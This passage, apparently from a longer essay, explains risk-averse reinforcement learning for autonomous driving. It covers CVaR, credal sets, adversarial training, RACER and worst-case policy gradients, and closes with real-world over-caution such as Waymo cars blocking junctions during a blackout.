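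The shortcut takes 91 moves and crosses twelve hazard squares, each with a 1.2% chance of a crash, so the chance of crashing is 1 − 0.988^12, or about 0.135. A car that arrives scores 300 − 91 = 209, and one that crashes scores about −85 on average, counting the moves before the crash. The shortcut's expected return is 169.4. The detour has no hazards and takes 136 moves, so it always returns 164, and a risk-neutral planner takes the shortcut because its expected return is higher.

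If a crash costs x more points, the shortcut's expected return falls by 0.135x. The two routes are equal when

169.4 − 0.135x = 164, which gives x = 5.4/0.135 = 40.

So if the crash reward is below about −80 instead of −40, the risk-neutral planner takes the detour.

The original penalty for a crash is very low. Together with the lost reward for arriving, it makes a crash as bad as 340 extra moves. If each move took a minute, the planner would treat a crash as equivalent to a delay of under six hours. A designer can choose a more realistic number, since reward is not money.

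A planner that maximises CVaR at 10%, the average outcome of the worst tenth of trips, also takes the detour. More than a tenth of shortcut trips end in a crash, so the worst tenth are all crashes. In this example, risk aversion and a realistic penalty lead to the same route.

### Hazards with no recorded crashes

If cars cross a hazard square 50 times, there is a 55% chance that none of them crash. If a planner then uses this data to estimate the probability of a crash there as zero, even a penalty of a million points has no effect on its decisions. CVaR doesn't help either, because the planner's estimated distribution of outcomes includes no crashes.

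Löhr and colleagues deal with this by giving the planner a range of plausible crash probabilities for each square, which they call a *credal set*. If the true probability is p, the chance of k safe crossings in a row is (1 − p)^k. The method keeps every p for which this chance is at least 15%, so the highest plausible value after k safe crossings is

1 − 0.15^(1/k).

| Safe crossings observed | Highest plausible chance of a crash |
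|---|---|
| 1 | 85% |
| 8 | 21% |
| 50 | 3.7% |
| 400 | 0.5% |

The planner then picks the route with the best CVaR under the least favourable probabilities in these ranges. After 50 safe crossings of each of the twelve hazard squares, the chance of a crash on the shortcut could still be as high as 37%. Löhr and colleagues gave the planner 10,000 observations of every ordinary square, which limits the plausible chance of a crash on the detour to 2.5%.

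An experiment compared three planners, giving each between 1 and 400 observations of each hazard square. The first maximised expected return from observed crash frequencies. It took the shortcut every time and crashed on about 13% of trips. The second used the same frequencies but maximised CVaR. It did no better with up to 67 observations per square, still crossed the hazard in 73% of runs with 90, and became safe only with 167 or more. The third, which used credal sets, took the detour from the first observation and never crashed.

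The record was perfect partly because the detour on this map had no hazards. The method also needs plenty of data on safe roads. If each ordinary square had only 50 safe crossings, the detour's plausible crash chance would be 99%, because it crosses so many of them, and the method could no longer identify it as the safer route.

At the start, the pessimistic probabilities provide most of the protection, rather than CVaR. After 50 safe crossings of each hazard square, a planner that maximised expected return using the highest plausible probabilities would also prefer the detour, by roughly 157 to 100. With more evidence, it would return to the shortcut unless the designer also corrected the crash penalty.

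An older way to deal with missing hazards is to create them during training. In *Risk Averse Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Pan, Seita and colleagues trained a driver in TORCS, a car-racing simulator, alongside an adversary that tried to make it crash. The driver learned alone for the first 550,000 steps, because it earned no reward if the adversary joined too early. After that, the two alternated, with the driver controlling the car for ten steps and the adversary for one.

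Each program made ten separate estimates of an action's value. The driver avoided actions on which the estimates disagreed, and the adversary sought them out. This disagreement measures uncertainty in the value estimates, not variance in the returns. The next table shows the average crash penalty per episode under different kinds of interference during testing.

| Training | No interference | Random interference | Adversary |
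|---|---|---|---|
| Standard program | −0.80 | −3.0 | −4.0 |
| Random interference, risk-averse driver | −0.09 | −0.4 | −2.0 |
| Adversary, neither program considers risk | −0.30 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| Adversary, both programs consider risk | −0.08 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

The driver resisted the adversary in testing only if it had been trained both to be risk-averse and against an adversary. Random interference in training rarely produced the sustained steering in one direction that puts a car into a wall. But an adversary can create only the dangers that the simulator allows, so if the simulator has no roadworks, the driver can't learn to stay out of them.

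### Fewer crashes and faster driving

In *RACER*, Stachowicz and Levine (2024) found that avoiding crashes during training sped up learning. They taught a one-tenth-scale car to drive as fast as possible over rough ground, where it could roll over or hit something.

RACER's program predicts the whole distribution of returns with several neural networks and maximises the CVaR of their combined predictions. If just one network predicts a rollover, the average predicted return barely changes but the CVaR drops sharply. The program also starts with a low speed limit and raises it only as its predictions give confidence that faster driving is safe.

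| Test | Method | Failures in training | Final speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real car | Standard | 4 | 2.92 m/s |
| Real car | RACER | 2 | 3.32 m/s |
| Simulation, flat ground | Standard | 287 | 5.87 m/s |
| Simulation, flat ground | RACER | 69 | 6.81 m/s |
| Simulation, bumpy ground | Standard | 363 | 4.23 m/s |
| Simulation, bumpy ground | RACER | 100 | 4.59 m/s |

Stachowicz and Levine suggest that crashes distort what the program learns about ordinary driving. The standard method adjusts its estimates to reduce squared errors, so one error of 10 counts as much as a hundred errors of 1, and a few crashes can dominate the adjustments. With fewer crashes, its networks can use more of their capacity to distinguish good driving from slightly better driving. The researchers didn't test this hypothesis separately.

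A version without the changing speed limit had 108 failures on flat ground and reached 6.92 m/s, so the limit prevented crashes but didn't make the car faster. A version without the special treatment of uncertainty had 122 failures and reached only 6.1 m/s. The car drove faster with moderate risk aversion than with none, but performance fell sharply at the most cautious settings. The evidence from the real car is thin, since two failures against four could easily be luck. The simulated results are stronger because each method had five training runs.

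None of these failures counted as ruin, because someone could put the car back on its wheels. The experiment supports premise 5 for a different reason. Bad episodes can spoil later learning. The experiment also qualifies the earlier point that avoiding dips in performance can slow learning. That danger is greatest when a program has to pass through bad results to find good ones, but RACER's car could start slowly and speed up.

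RACER doesn't guarantee safety, and Stachowicz and Levine say that full-sized driverless cars would need such a guarantee. RACER combines bad luck and missing knowledge into one measure with one setting. A later method by Löhr and colleagues, which also combines CVaR with uncertainty, has one setting for how much of the bad tail counts and another for how unlikely an explanation the planner should still consider. A designer can therefore make the planner very cautious about unknown roads without also making it very averse to familiar risks.

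### When caution blocks the road

A car that stops whenever it is unsure can be a danger to others. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo taxis stopped at dark traffic lights and blocked junctions, and the company suspended its service. Waymo said the cars had sent remote staff so many requests to confirm what to do that replies were slow. Requesting help is a sensible rule for one car, but not for hundreds at once. The Cruise taxi that dragged a pedestrian was also following a rule meant for safety, which was to leave traffic after a collision.

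Unexpected braking can cause crashes too. In many of the early crashes that companies reported to California, a human driver ran into the back of a test car. That is consistent with excessive caution but doesn't prove it, because people also run into the backs of cars waiting at red lights. Waymo's 82% reduction covers crashes regardless of fault, so it includes any that its cars provoked by stopping suddenly, but not crashes between other vehicles trying to get around a stationary taxi.

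Keeping driverless cars off the road can also lead to injuries. If Waymo's figures held for every trip, there would be about three more injury crashes for every million miles its customers drove themselves instead of riding in its cars. The figure is probably lower for freeways, since human drivers have fewer injury crashes per mile there.

The clearest experimental evidence of excessive caution comes from Tang, Zhang and Salakhutdinov (2019), in *Worst Cases Policy Gradients*. They trained a program to turn left across traffic and to merge onto a highway in a simulator, with an adjustable risk level from near 0, for the most cautious driving, to 1. Their printed formula for CVaR isn't the standard one, so the levels are best read as an ordering. They then tested it in faster or denser traffic than it had trained on. In the merging task, the results across six such conditions were:

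| Risk level | Crashes | Completed merges |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0–1% | 1–7% |
| 0.3 | 0–1% | 43–57% |
| 0.6 | 0–2% | 70–94% |
| 1 | 8–18% | 76–92% |
| Ordinary risk-neutral program | 1–5% | 95–99% |

At the most cautious level, the car rarely merged, so it rarely crashed. At the same level it completed every left turn without a crash, but more slowly. The ordinary program in the last row crashed much less than the new one did at level 1, which was meant to be risk-neutral. Some of the apparent benefit of lowering the risk level may therefore reflect how poorly the new program learned to drive at level 1.

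Tang and colleagues had first tried to get safer driving by changing the crash reward from −50 to −1,000, and found that the car often didn't attempt the manoeuvre. Not finishing scored 0 and finishing in 50 steps scored about 28, so with a crash reward of −50, an attempt was worthwhile if the chance of a crash was below 36%. At −1,000, the chance had to be below 2.8%. A designer who raises the crash penalty also has to set a realistic penalty for sitting still, or refusing to drive becomes the best policy.

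The usual reply to the objection is that caution can vary with the situation. Tang and colleagues' program takes the risk level as an input, so an operator can change the level without retraining the program. They left open how a car might choose the level itself.

*Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings* (Zhang, Cheung and colleagues, 2020) describes a program that drives more cautiously when it is less certain of the outcome. The program first trains in many simulated settings, where crashes do no harm, and learns how much its predictions can vary from one setting to another. In a new setting, it judges each plan by the worst half of the outcomes it predicts. At first those outcomes vary widely, so it avoids plans that might end badly. As it gathers experience, the range of predicted outcomes narrows, and the same rule allows bolder driving. In tests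 that included driving a wider car than before, the program earned more reward with fewer failures than the methods it was compared with.

Waymo currently varies its caution by type of road. Its cars carry passengers without a driver on ordinary streets, while on freeways it tests them only with specialists behind the wheel. This limits the harm from a weakness only if someone has already noticed it.
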